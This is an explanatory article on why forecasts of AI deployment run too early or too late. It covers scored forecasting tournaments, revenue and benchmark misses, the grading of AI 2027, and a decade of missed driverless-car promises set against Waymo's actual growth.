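# Why forecasts of AI deployment run too early or too late

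## What a deployment forecast claims and how it can miss

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will come into everyday use have been both too early and too late. Around 2017, executives at car and technology companies gave dates for the arrival of self-driving cars. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), records that none of the promises due by the end of 2025 was met on time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reached close to 53 percent of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, spreading faster than the personal computer or the internet.

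A deployment forecast predicts when, or how widely, an AI system will be in real use, as opposed to what it can do in a test. It is an overprediction if deployment comes later or is narrower than forecast, and an underprediction if deployment comes earlier or is wider. Resolution means judging the forecast against what happened, by rules fixed in advance. Investors, regulators and people choosing a career act on these forecasts, so it matters which way the forecasts tend to err, and why.

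### Four claims that sound alike

A person who says that AI will drive taxis by 2030 could mean any of four things. A car might complete a test route with nobody at the wheel. A company might sell driverless rides to the public. Driverless cars might carry a large share of a city's taxi passengers. Or they might have changed the economy, for example by lowering drivers' earnings or leading fewer households to own a car. Each of these stages can come years after the one before.

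*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, covers forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It similarly separates capability (a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it), deployment (widely used products or workflows include it) and transformation (it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security). Computer scientists mostly forecast capability, and economists mostly forecast transformation. A forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on labor until 2045 can therefore both be right.

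In a single 2023 survey, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. Some of that 69-year gap probably comes from the wording, since Sarma and colleagues report that rephrasing a question can move answers by a decade or more.

Their middle stage leaves little room for products that are on sale but that few people use, such as AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). In summer 2026, Brooks had trouble finding a San Francisco bus ad for AI that was not for agents. Yet businesses' use of agents was still in single digits in nearly every department, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*.

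Brooks, who has worked in AI for 50 years and founded several robot companies, sorts the same ground by speed. In August 2026 Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, gave rough durations:

- New research ideas take ten to twenty years to become solid laboratory demonstrations, and sometimes much longer. A gold rush often follows, with a major tweak every six months or so.
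- Hype can take an idea from obscurity to the daily business press very quickly. The bus advertisements for agents appeared within about a year.
- Deployment at scale, from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, typically takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware.
- Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale.

Brooks thinks it is a mistake to jump between these scales, for instance to see laboratories improve a technique every six months and expect businesses to change at the same rate. His example for hardware is the driverless car. He heard a talk in 1987 about one that drove on a freeway outside Munich, rode in a forerunner of today's Waymo taxis in 2012, and in 2026 could hail a Waymo in San Francisco. The company had a license for about 4,000 vehicles there, still a tiny number compared with the city's other cars.

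### Does software take 20 years to spread?

Brooks supports his figure for software with the history of Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began in 1969. Commercial versions shipped 15 years later, the free version called Linux followed in 1991, and Microsoft adopted Linux only in 2012. He argues that although copies cost nothing to make, many firms wait to see how others fare, and some do not want to change how they work.

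Sarma and colleagues accept that older technologies took effect slowly. After American factories began to adopt electric power, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector. But they warn against assuming the same delay for AI, because companies can distribute software almost instantly over the internet, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Generative AI also appears to have spread faster than the personal computer. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* put US adoption at 39.4 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 in August 2024, whereas the personal computer had reached only 20 percent three years after its mass introduction. About a year later, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) put the AI figure at 54.6 percent.

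A reader commented on Brooks's post that generative AI might shorten the cycle to perhaps ten years. Brooks replied that people had believed the same of their own time in every example he had used. His reply is a fair warning about enthusiasm, but it does not address the adoption figures.

A better defense of Brooks starts from what the surveys count as use. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) counts adults who use the tools for any purpose, at work or outside it, so a person who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as a programmer who works with one all day. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports 62 percent adoption in May 2026. Nearly 90 percent of users reported weekly use, but only a quarter reported daily use, so daily users were roughly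 16 percent of the people surveyed.

None of this amounts to a changed economy yet. In July 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* described adoption as about as rapid as that of personal computers in the 1980s, with uncertain effects on productivity growth. Brooks's figure of 20 years looks wrong for a person trying a chatbot on a phone, but he is describing companies that have to rebuild their work around the software, and we don't yet know whether it is wrong for them.

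### Timing error and level error

A forecast that names a date can be too early or too late. Its timing error is the actual date minus the forecast date, so a positive error means that the event came later than forecast and the forecaster overpredicted. In an invented example, a company promises in January 2020 to open a driverless delivery service to every resident of a city by July 1, 2023. The service opens on January 1, 2026, six years after the promise instead of three and a half, so the timing error is 2.5 years.

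Suppose the company also promised service in a second city by July 1, 2022, and on July 1, 2026 nobody there can order a delivery. The error is at least four years, and it keeps growing until the service opens, if it ever does. Statisticians call such an observation censored. The company's average error across the two cities is at least 3.25 years, but a scorer who leaves out the second city as unresolved would report only 2.5 years.

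Ignoring open questions can also make forecasts look too late, when most of the forecast dates still lie ahead. Charles Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covers AI questions on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. Of 41 questions asking for a date, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast. The first results from any batch of long-range questions will lean early, because questions about events that happen late are still open. The six early results therefore don't establish that the forecasts as a whole were too late.

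Dillon corrected for this by checking how many of all 41 questions the users had expected to resolve by then. They had given eleven questions at least a 25 percent chance. Even at the lowest probability in each of Dillon's bands (25, 50 and 75 percent), nearly six of the eleven should have resolved, but four had. By this measure, the users leaned slightly toward overprediction. Dillon put little weight on this result because the sample was small and one of the open questions arguably should have counted as resolved.

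Some forecasts name a quantity instead of a date. Their level error is the actual figure divided by the forecast. If an analyst expects a coding assistant to have 2 million paying users at the end of 2025 and it has 5 million, the level error is 2.5, an underprediction. If it has only 500,000, the error is 0.25, an overprediction. A high level error therefore means the forecast was too cautious about deployment, whereas a high timing error means it was too optimistic. An analyst who is once four times too low and once four times too high has level errors of 4 and 0.25. Their ordinary average is about 2.1, which wrongly suggests a tendency to underpredict, while their geometric mean, here the square root of their product, is 1.

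A scorer who knows the growth rate can convert a level error into a timing error, or the reverse. If the number of users doubles every year and the actual number is 2.5 times the forecast, the product reached the forecast figure about 16 months early. At growth of 10 percent a year, the same ratio means it was almost ten years early. A large ratio can therefore be a small timing error when growth is fast. This matters when comparing forecasts about cars and chatbots, because people have mostly scored car forecasts by date and chatbot forecasts by quantity.

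The form of a forecast also limits how it can be wrong. A promise to deliver "by 2025" can miss only by being too early. Brooks mostly forecasts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date, which can miss only by being too late. In 2018 he wrote that electric cars would make up 30 percent of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from July 2026, he scored this forecast as correct but called the date probably wildly optimistic.

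### What counts as deployed

Whether a forecast missed, and by how much, depends on how the event is defined. In 2018 Brooks also predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025, he wrote, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He still does not count it as a miss, because remote workers help the cars in situations they cannot handle. He argues that when he made the prediction, a self-driving car meant one that took its passenger to the requested destination with no further human control. He has a scoring category for such cases called "hemming and hawing".

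In January 2026, in calvinfo's thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard* on the forum Hacker News, a commenter named bhelkey accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo had reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024. Another commenter replied that the companies were the ones rules lawyering, because a disengagement means that the car reverts fully to manual control. Remote help does not count as a disengagement, the commenter said, and the companies keep its frequency secret. In response, bhelkey conceded that Waymo's cars would not qualify as driverless if they needed help every 10 to 20 minutes.

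The complaint is stronger for home robots. Brooks had predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could navigate around almost any cluttered American home before 2026. When he scored that forecast, he ruled out small four-legged robots, partly because they are unsafe around children and can do nothing useful once they arrive. The commenter bhelkey noted that the 2018 wording required neither safety around children nor usefulness, although other commenters thought that a robot scrambling over clutter was not navigating around it.

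Brooks has a reason beyond pride for the strict reading on taxis. Every paid helper reduces the savings from removing the driver, which slows the spread to new cities. An investor should care about that, but a taxi driver worried about work may care only that there is no driver in the car.

One option is to score a forecast under both definitions and see whether the result changes. Brooks did something close to this in July 2026 with his prediction that 50 large US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. For this forecast alone, he agreed to count cars with remote helpers, though not cars with a safety driver on board. He still judged his prediction correct, because he expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and it would then have to grow fivefold in a year. He also closed the question 18 months before its date. That is probably harmless here, but forecasters who choose when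 to close a question lose some of the discipline of a fixed rule.

### The forecasts people remember

Careful scoring does not help much if the forecasts collected are unrepresentative. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* lists reasons why early dates for human-level AI are published more often than late ones. People publish what they think will surprise others. Someone who expects a great upheaval in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and optimists are more likely to join the field.

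People who compile forecasts also introduce bias through which ones they record. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for human in conversation. One well-known dataset recorded Kurzweil's yes as a prediction but omitted Kapor's no. AI Impacts tried to measure the combined effect by comparing public statements with surveys, where people answer whether or not they have anything striking to say. The median date in the public statements was earlier by less than a decade. That estimate is for human-level AI, and the size may differ for products, but a company with no launch date to announce has just as little reason to make a public statement.

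People later remember published forecasts as bolder than they were. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced famous failed AI forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, found that several were weaker than their reputation. In 1960, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". In the same passage, he expected people to keep many jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, including rough manual work and face-to-face service. Simon was wrong about capability, but he had not forecast the deployment that later readers attribute to him. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained at least one clear error, the wrong first name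 for Alan Turing.

Meanwhile, people forgot the less quotable views of the time. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42 percent thought human-level machines were more than 50 years away. Muehlhauser also found that about 70 percent of the individual predictions in one much-used collection came from three narrow groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and the people one interviewer contacted in 2011 and 2012.

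Underpredictions are often missing simply because nobody made a forecast. In 2018 Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023. He counts that as a success, but admits he had no idea it would be large language models, the technology inside chatbots. His 2018 list includes a conversational agent that could keep track of a long exchange, but it doesn't forecast how many people would use one or what they would pay, so there is no figure from which to calculate a level error.

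## What scored forecasts show about the direction of error

Many people who follow AI believe that forecasters underestimate its performance on tests and overestimate its performance in practice. If they are right, most deployment forecasts should turn out too high. Several groups have scored enough forecasts to check this, but most of their questions are about benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, because test scores are easy to look up. Few questions are about what people pay for AI, and even fewer are about how many people use it.

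### Early benchmark forecasts

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned a prize tournament on AI progress from Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked whether the forecasts had been too high or too low. A Metaculus forecast of a quantity spreads probability over a range of values, so each outcome falls at some percentile of the forecast. If forecasts are unbiased, the outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles. Too many outcomes in the upper half means the forecasts were too low.

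Prieto found no overall bias across the 69 questions because errors in opposite directions canceled out. Benchmark scores were higher than the users expected, while computing power and the number of new papers in branches of machine learning were lower. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also lower than expected, but by too little to rule out chance. Forecasts that were too high were often far too high, with the outcome falling below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th.

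Prieto doubted that these results support the common belief as strongly as they appear to. Some of the computing questions covered supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, with little connection to AI. Six-month paper counts may depend on when conferences are held. Most of the questions also came due before or just after the release of ChatGPT. No category measured use, and a company's market value at best reflects expectations of future use, so the tournament supports only the half of the belief that concerns tests.

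A second tournament found larger errors on benchmarks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

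| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

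The four results are not fully independent, because all of them depended on large language models improving quickly. The participants made their forecasts just before ChatGPT came out, and anyone who failed to foresee that improvement would have missed all four. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar experiment by the researcher Steinhardt, who collected benchmark forecasts between 2021 and 2023. Forecasts by superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were too low by the widest margin. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

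The forecasters who underestimated AI progress in 2022 also overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were evidently not cautious about technology in general. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Plants that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, about 3% of the 0.32 million that superforecasters expected and 2% of the 0.60 million that experts expected. Of the resolved questions, the one on carbon capture came closest to measuring deployment, and its forecasts were far too high. But a capture plant takes years to build and needs someone to pay for it, so it may be a poor guide to software.

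Individual participants in this tournament did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In late 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, opened a survey on what would happen by the end of 2025. It attracted 421 respondents, mostly through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group, describes them as fairly junior. Some professional or academic experience in AI was reported by 73 percent, and most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

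| Question | Figure on the survey form | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
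| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were much better than those of 2022. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. However, respondents were helped by news that came out while the survey was open. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent and the best SWE-bench score to about 72 percent. The organizers later updated the form, so some respondents had a much better starting point than others.

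Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, submitted her answers about a week before the o3 announcement. She later wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and had badly underestimated revenue. She called this the reverse of the conventional wisdom. She thought she had made the conventional mistake in earlier years, but she had no written forecasts to check.

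Other forecasters were too low on the same tests. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began to survey the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report the first answers of its 339 experts. In mid-2025 the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to be 31 percent by the end of the year, and the median member of the public expected 27 percent. The actual best score was 40.7 percent, so the experts' level error was 1.3. They did worse than the AI Digest's respondents, even though they were forecasting half a year less ahead and had a more recent score of 19 percent to start from. Belief in fast progress does not seem to explain the AI Digest respondents' better result, because those who expected human-level machines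 by 2030 did no better than the rest.

The panel's forecasts for 2026 also look too low. The research organization METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model can complete at a given success rate, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked for the longest horizon at 80 percent success by the end of 2026. Experts said 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

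Cotra's own errors changed direction as well. In January 2026 she listed five tasks she thought AI would probably manage by the end of the year and five harder ones she thought it probably would not. Scoring them in mid-August for Planned Obsolescence (2026), she judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was far ahead, but AI was still far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests. She could not decide about a child's birthday party, because AI seemed able to do every part of the job but she knew of no documented case in which it had done the whole job. She was least surprised by the results for the party and the wedding, the tasks closest to what people would pay an assistant to do.

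### The Riemann hypothesis and the rules of a question

One long-range forecast came true much sooner than expected. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize. Mathematicians had solved only one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median probabilities as 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040.

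On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of the six open problems, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in Understanding AI, reported that he had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The community that maintains Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified it the next day. The event that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance of happening by 2040 had, in substance, happened 14 months after the survey.

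The forecasting questions have not formally resolved, though. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviewed Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and coauthor of the LEAP study, about the resolution criteria. The problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. Five specialists must also agree that AI's part was original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI. Because of these conditions, Mayland put the chance of a yes at 2 percent for the 2027 question and 40 percent for the 2030 question. The 2027 question will resolve no, so his 2 percent will score very well even though the proof appeared in 2026. The only earlier award came seven years after publication, and a similar delay would make the 2030 question resolve no too.

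So a low probability on this question may reflect doubt about AI or only a careful reading of the rules, and several of the skeptical panelists cited the two-year wait. In a November 2025 forecast on Metaculus, users' median date for the next solution of a Millennium problem was September 2031, almost five years after Alpöge's proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, 21 users gave a median of December 2059, which would be a timing error of minus 33 years. That is a less fair test, since anyone who looks for old forecasts after a surprise will pick the problem that was solved.

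### The revenue miss of 2025

The AI Digest's respondents were far too low on annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve), the question closest to deployment. Their median forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The outcome was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times the forecast.

Part of the error came from the survey form, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Epoch AI calculated that tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, still more than a third too low.

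A slightly different calculation attributes less of the miss to the respondents' judgment. Their median forecast was 3.4 times the figure on the form. If they had applied the same multiple to the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, they would have forecast about $21.8 billion. The correct figure was 1.36 times the one they saw, and actual growth was 4.75-fold, or 1.4 times the 3.4-fold growth they expected. In proportional terms, the outdated figure explains about half of the miss, and underestimated growth explains the rest.

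Some respondents may instead have forecast revenue for the whole of 2025, which would be much lower than annualized revenue. Of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualized revenue, two clearly meant the full year, and the others were vague. Cotra, who forecast $17 billion, said she had misread the question this way but concluded that it hadn't mattered, because she had just multiplied the figure on the form.

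A more aggressive forecast came closer. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from useful assistants to superhuman researchers within three years. It put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $18 billion by the end of 2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that the company reached about $20 billion. Even forecasters who were too early on most other measures slightly underestimated revenue.

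This is good evidence that people who expected rapid progress still underpredicted sales in 2025. But it covers one year and three companies, and Cotra was one of the 421, so her miss is not separate evidence. Her forecast for the same three companies in December 2026 is $110 billion, with a 20 percent chance of less than $60 billion and a 20 percent chance of more than $300 billion.

### Forecasters who grade themselves

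The AI Futures Project graded its scenario by pace, where 100 percent means that events kept to the schedule and 50 percent means that they moved half as fast. In February 2026 it put the overall pace at about 65 percent. The parts differed widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had the best score rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 percent.
- The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 66 percent of the pace on the graph that the group had published. The graph contained an error, and against a corrected version the pace was 104 percent.
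- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, when the scenario had a company reach it in June.
- Computing power was mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest single training run.
- The speedup that AI gave to AI companies' own software research was behind schedule, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how large the speedup was to begin with.

The 65 percent figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep that topic from dominating. A plain average of all the predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. In August 2026 the group raised its overall estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Faster progress may explain some of the increase, but the group had also dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, where the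 scenario had been too early. The scenario's worst error by then was overpredicting public concern about AI, which the AI Digest's respondents had also done.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year for the next twelve months. Its team has graded 69 of them, made between 2018 and 2025, as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The team attributes the misses more to timing than to direction. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. By 2022, chips were at the center of American export controls.

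Forecasts with a deadline nearly always miss by overpredicting, so these misses don't necessarily show a habit of overprediction. One of the few misses in the opposite direction was a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off. Among the predictions from 2018 to 2024, the team did best on products, adoption and company behavior, with seven hits out of ten. It did worst on investment and geopolitics, with one hit out of four in each. These samples are too small to support a firm conclusion, but they don't suggest that the team found adoption especially hard to predict.

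Brooks uses the opposite format, giving "no earlier than" dates. In January 2026 he concluded that his 2018 list had held up well and had been, if anything, a little too optimistic, although he thinks many readers took him for a pessimist at the time. He acknowledges that he almost predicted Bitcoin would fall to $200, which would have been wrong, but dropped the idea because he knew too little about the market. He also made no prediction about SpaceX's Falcon 9, and was greatly surprised when its total launches grew from 46 to 582 in eight years. These omissions don't affect his score.

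### Do people overpredict usefulness?

The belief about benchmarks fits the forecasts made up to 2022 well. After that, whether it fits depends on who was forecasting and when. For 2025, the AI Digest's respondents were about right, Cotra and the AI Futures Project were too high, and the LEAP panel was too low. Cotra was then too low for 2026. Because the same person's error can change direction from one year to the next, the belief is not much of a guide to the next forecast.

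The belief about usefulness is harder to test, because people mean different things by the word. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's version, in which models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the skeptics predict. Epoch AI thought the survey largely supported this, with revenue as a possible exception. But the only other question on AI's place in society was about public concern, and people can find AI very useful without naming it as the country's biggest problem.

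The best evidence for Patel's view is the research speedup in *AI 2027*. In a randomized trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Coding benchmarks at the time would have led most people to expect the opposite. Meanwhile, companies were paying amounts for such tools that few forecasters had foreseen. People seem to have underpredicted spending on AI and overpredicted its measured benefit. Both can be true, since a company may buy a tool long before it learns to use it well. Someone forecasting deployment needs to decide whether they are predicting spending or measured benefit.

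Most participants in these scored sets were volunteers, researchers or practiced forecasters. Few were executives with a product to sell, though such executives supplied many of the best-known dates for driverless cars. No set has a resolved question on how widely people use robots or driverless taxis, or on AI in hospitals or schools. The benchmark and revenue errors therefore can't show whether forecasts about machines in the physical world tend to run too early or too late.

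### Two open questions about use in 2030

LEAP includes two such questions, and both will take years to resolve. One is about the share of American ride-hailing trips taken in vehicles that need no human driver within their operating area. Murphy and colleagues estimated that share at 0.27 percent for late 2024 by dividing Waymo's roughly 36,000 daily rides by an estimated 13.6 million daily trips.

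| Median forecast | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7% | 20% |
| Public | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 8% |

To reach the experts' forecast of 7 percent in 2027, the share would have to triple every year from 2024. Growth of about 40 percent a year would then be enough to reach their 20 percent in 2030. Mayland doubled the share each year, which gave him 2.2 percent for 2027, far below the experts, and 17.3 percent for 2030, close to them. He suspects that they assumed driverless cars would spread as fast as AI improves, and gave too little weight to the work of building vehicles and satisfying regulators city by city. The 2027 result should show whether he was right. Among members of the public whose earlier accuracy was known, the less accurate tended to expect more driverless trips, but the relationship was weak.

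The other question is what share of American work hours generative AI will assist. For 2030, the median expert said 18 percent and the median member of the public said 10 percent. As in the AI Digest survey, the starting figure was too low. The panel saw 2 percent for late 2024, which a later revision raised to about 4.1 percent. Anyone who forecast by multiplying the starting figure would have given a higher forecast from the revised one.

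The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share had reached 6.3 percent by the second quarter of 2026. If it keeps growing by the same proportion each year, it will be around 20 percent at the end of 2030, about what the experts expected. If it instead gains the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach only 12 or 13 percent, much closer to what the public expected.

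## Driverless cars: a decade of dates that passed

The best evidence on driverless cars comes from dates that companies, officials and researchers publicly announced. Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues (2023) collected such dates in *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future* and compared them with what happened. None of the forecasts of mass deployment had come true by September 2022.

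The team searched four databases for articles and reports published since 1990 and read 633 of them in full. A hundred contained a forecast for passenger cars in the United States or worldwide, but most of these repeated someone else's forecast. The team followed the citations back and arrived at 43 sources with 67 original forecasts. Six concerned automated highways, an older idea in which equipment in the road would help guide the cars. Of the rest, eight predicted when the technology would be ready, 27 predicted when consumers would be able to buy or use it, and 26 predicted its share of vehicles, travel or revenue.

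Companies had made too many forecasts for the same kind of search, so the team looked through newspapers and press releases for statements by the major developers and listed 36. They warn that this sample may be biased, and news coverage probably favors bolder promises.

The median forecast in the research literature put commercial availability 6 years away, taking the earlier date where a source gave a range. The companies' median was 4.5 years for private cars and 3.5 years for ride services.

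Many of these forecasts were not yet due in 2022. Agrawal and colleagues marked 23 of the 36 company forecasts as missed, and 11 of the other 13 named a year after 2022. All but four of the 26 market-share forecasts were for 2030 or later. These later forecasts don't look promising either. Most forecasts of driverless cars' share of all vehicles were for 10 to 25 percent by 2030, which in the United States alone would mean tens of millions of cars. Waymo, which leads the country in driverless rides, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026).

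The result also depends on what counts as arrival. The industry uses a scale of automation from SAE International, an engineering society. A Level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds and weather its makers designed it for. A Level 5 car could go anywhere a human driver can.

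The median forecast in the literature put Level 4 availability 5 years away. Such a forecast made in 2015 would have pointed to 2020, when Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix. That forecast would be correct if availability meant only that an ordinary person could take a driverless ride somewhere. But Agrawal and colleagues were asking about mass deployment, and one service area in Arizona falls far short of that.

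### Promises and outcomes

The companies' own promises, as Agrawal and colleagues list them, missed by years:

| Company | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google | In 2012: self-driving cars commercially available before 2017 | Waymo, its former car project, opened driverless taxi rides to the public in October 2020 |
| Tesla | In 2016: driverless cars available in 2018 | Tesla still sells its driving software to owners as a supervised system |
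| Cruise | In 2017: commercial launch at scale in cities by 2019 | California let it charge for rides in parts of San Francisco in 2022, then suspended its permits in 2023 |
| Ford | In 2017: Level 4 cars in production for ride services by 2021 | Ford gave up its self-driving project in October 2022 and took a $2.7 billion loss |
| Tesla | In 2019: a driverless taxi service run by Tesla owners in 2020 | Tesla began a service with its own cars, and human supervisors, in June 2025 |

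Google was off by almost four years if a taxi ride satisfies its promise, but if it meant a car that people could buy, the error is already about ten years and growing. Ford never built the service it promised, and Cruise never reached the scale it promised, so neither error will have a final value.

Tesla replaced each missed date with another in the near future. It promised a coast-to-coast driverless trip for 2017. In 2017 it said full autonomy was two years away, and in 2021 it said the technology would be ready by the end of that year.

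Chris Urmson, who had led Google's car project, revised his forecast much further. In 2014 he predicted that his son would never need a driver's license, because self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2019, when the boy reached driving age. In 2019 he forecast hundreds, potentially thousands, of such cars on the road by 2024. The later forecast seems to have been about right. Oh reports in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. That would have taken 300 to 400 cars if they were about as busy as Waymo's cars were in 2026.

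### Waymo from 2020 to 2026

Five years passed between Waymo's first driverless ride on public roads and its first driverless service for the public. Waymo (2020) reports that Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in October 2015 in a small car with a top speed of 25 miles an hour. In 2020, before the public launch, 5 to 10 percent of the company's rides were driverless, and these were open only to early riders who had signed confidentiality agreements. On October 8, 2020, Waymo began offering driverless rides to its ordinary customers in Phoenix.

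Expansion was slow at first. More than two years later, Waymo (2022) announced driverless rides between downtown Phoenix and a train station serving the city's airport. Paid rides then grew quickly, from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026, doubling about every six and a half months. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) reports 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024.

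In November 2026 Waymo was still reporting more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). By then it served 13 areas of the United States, up from six in February (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Collins (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, counted 15 cities, probably because some areas include more than one.

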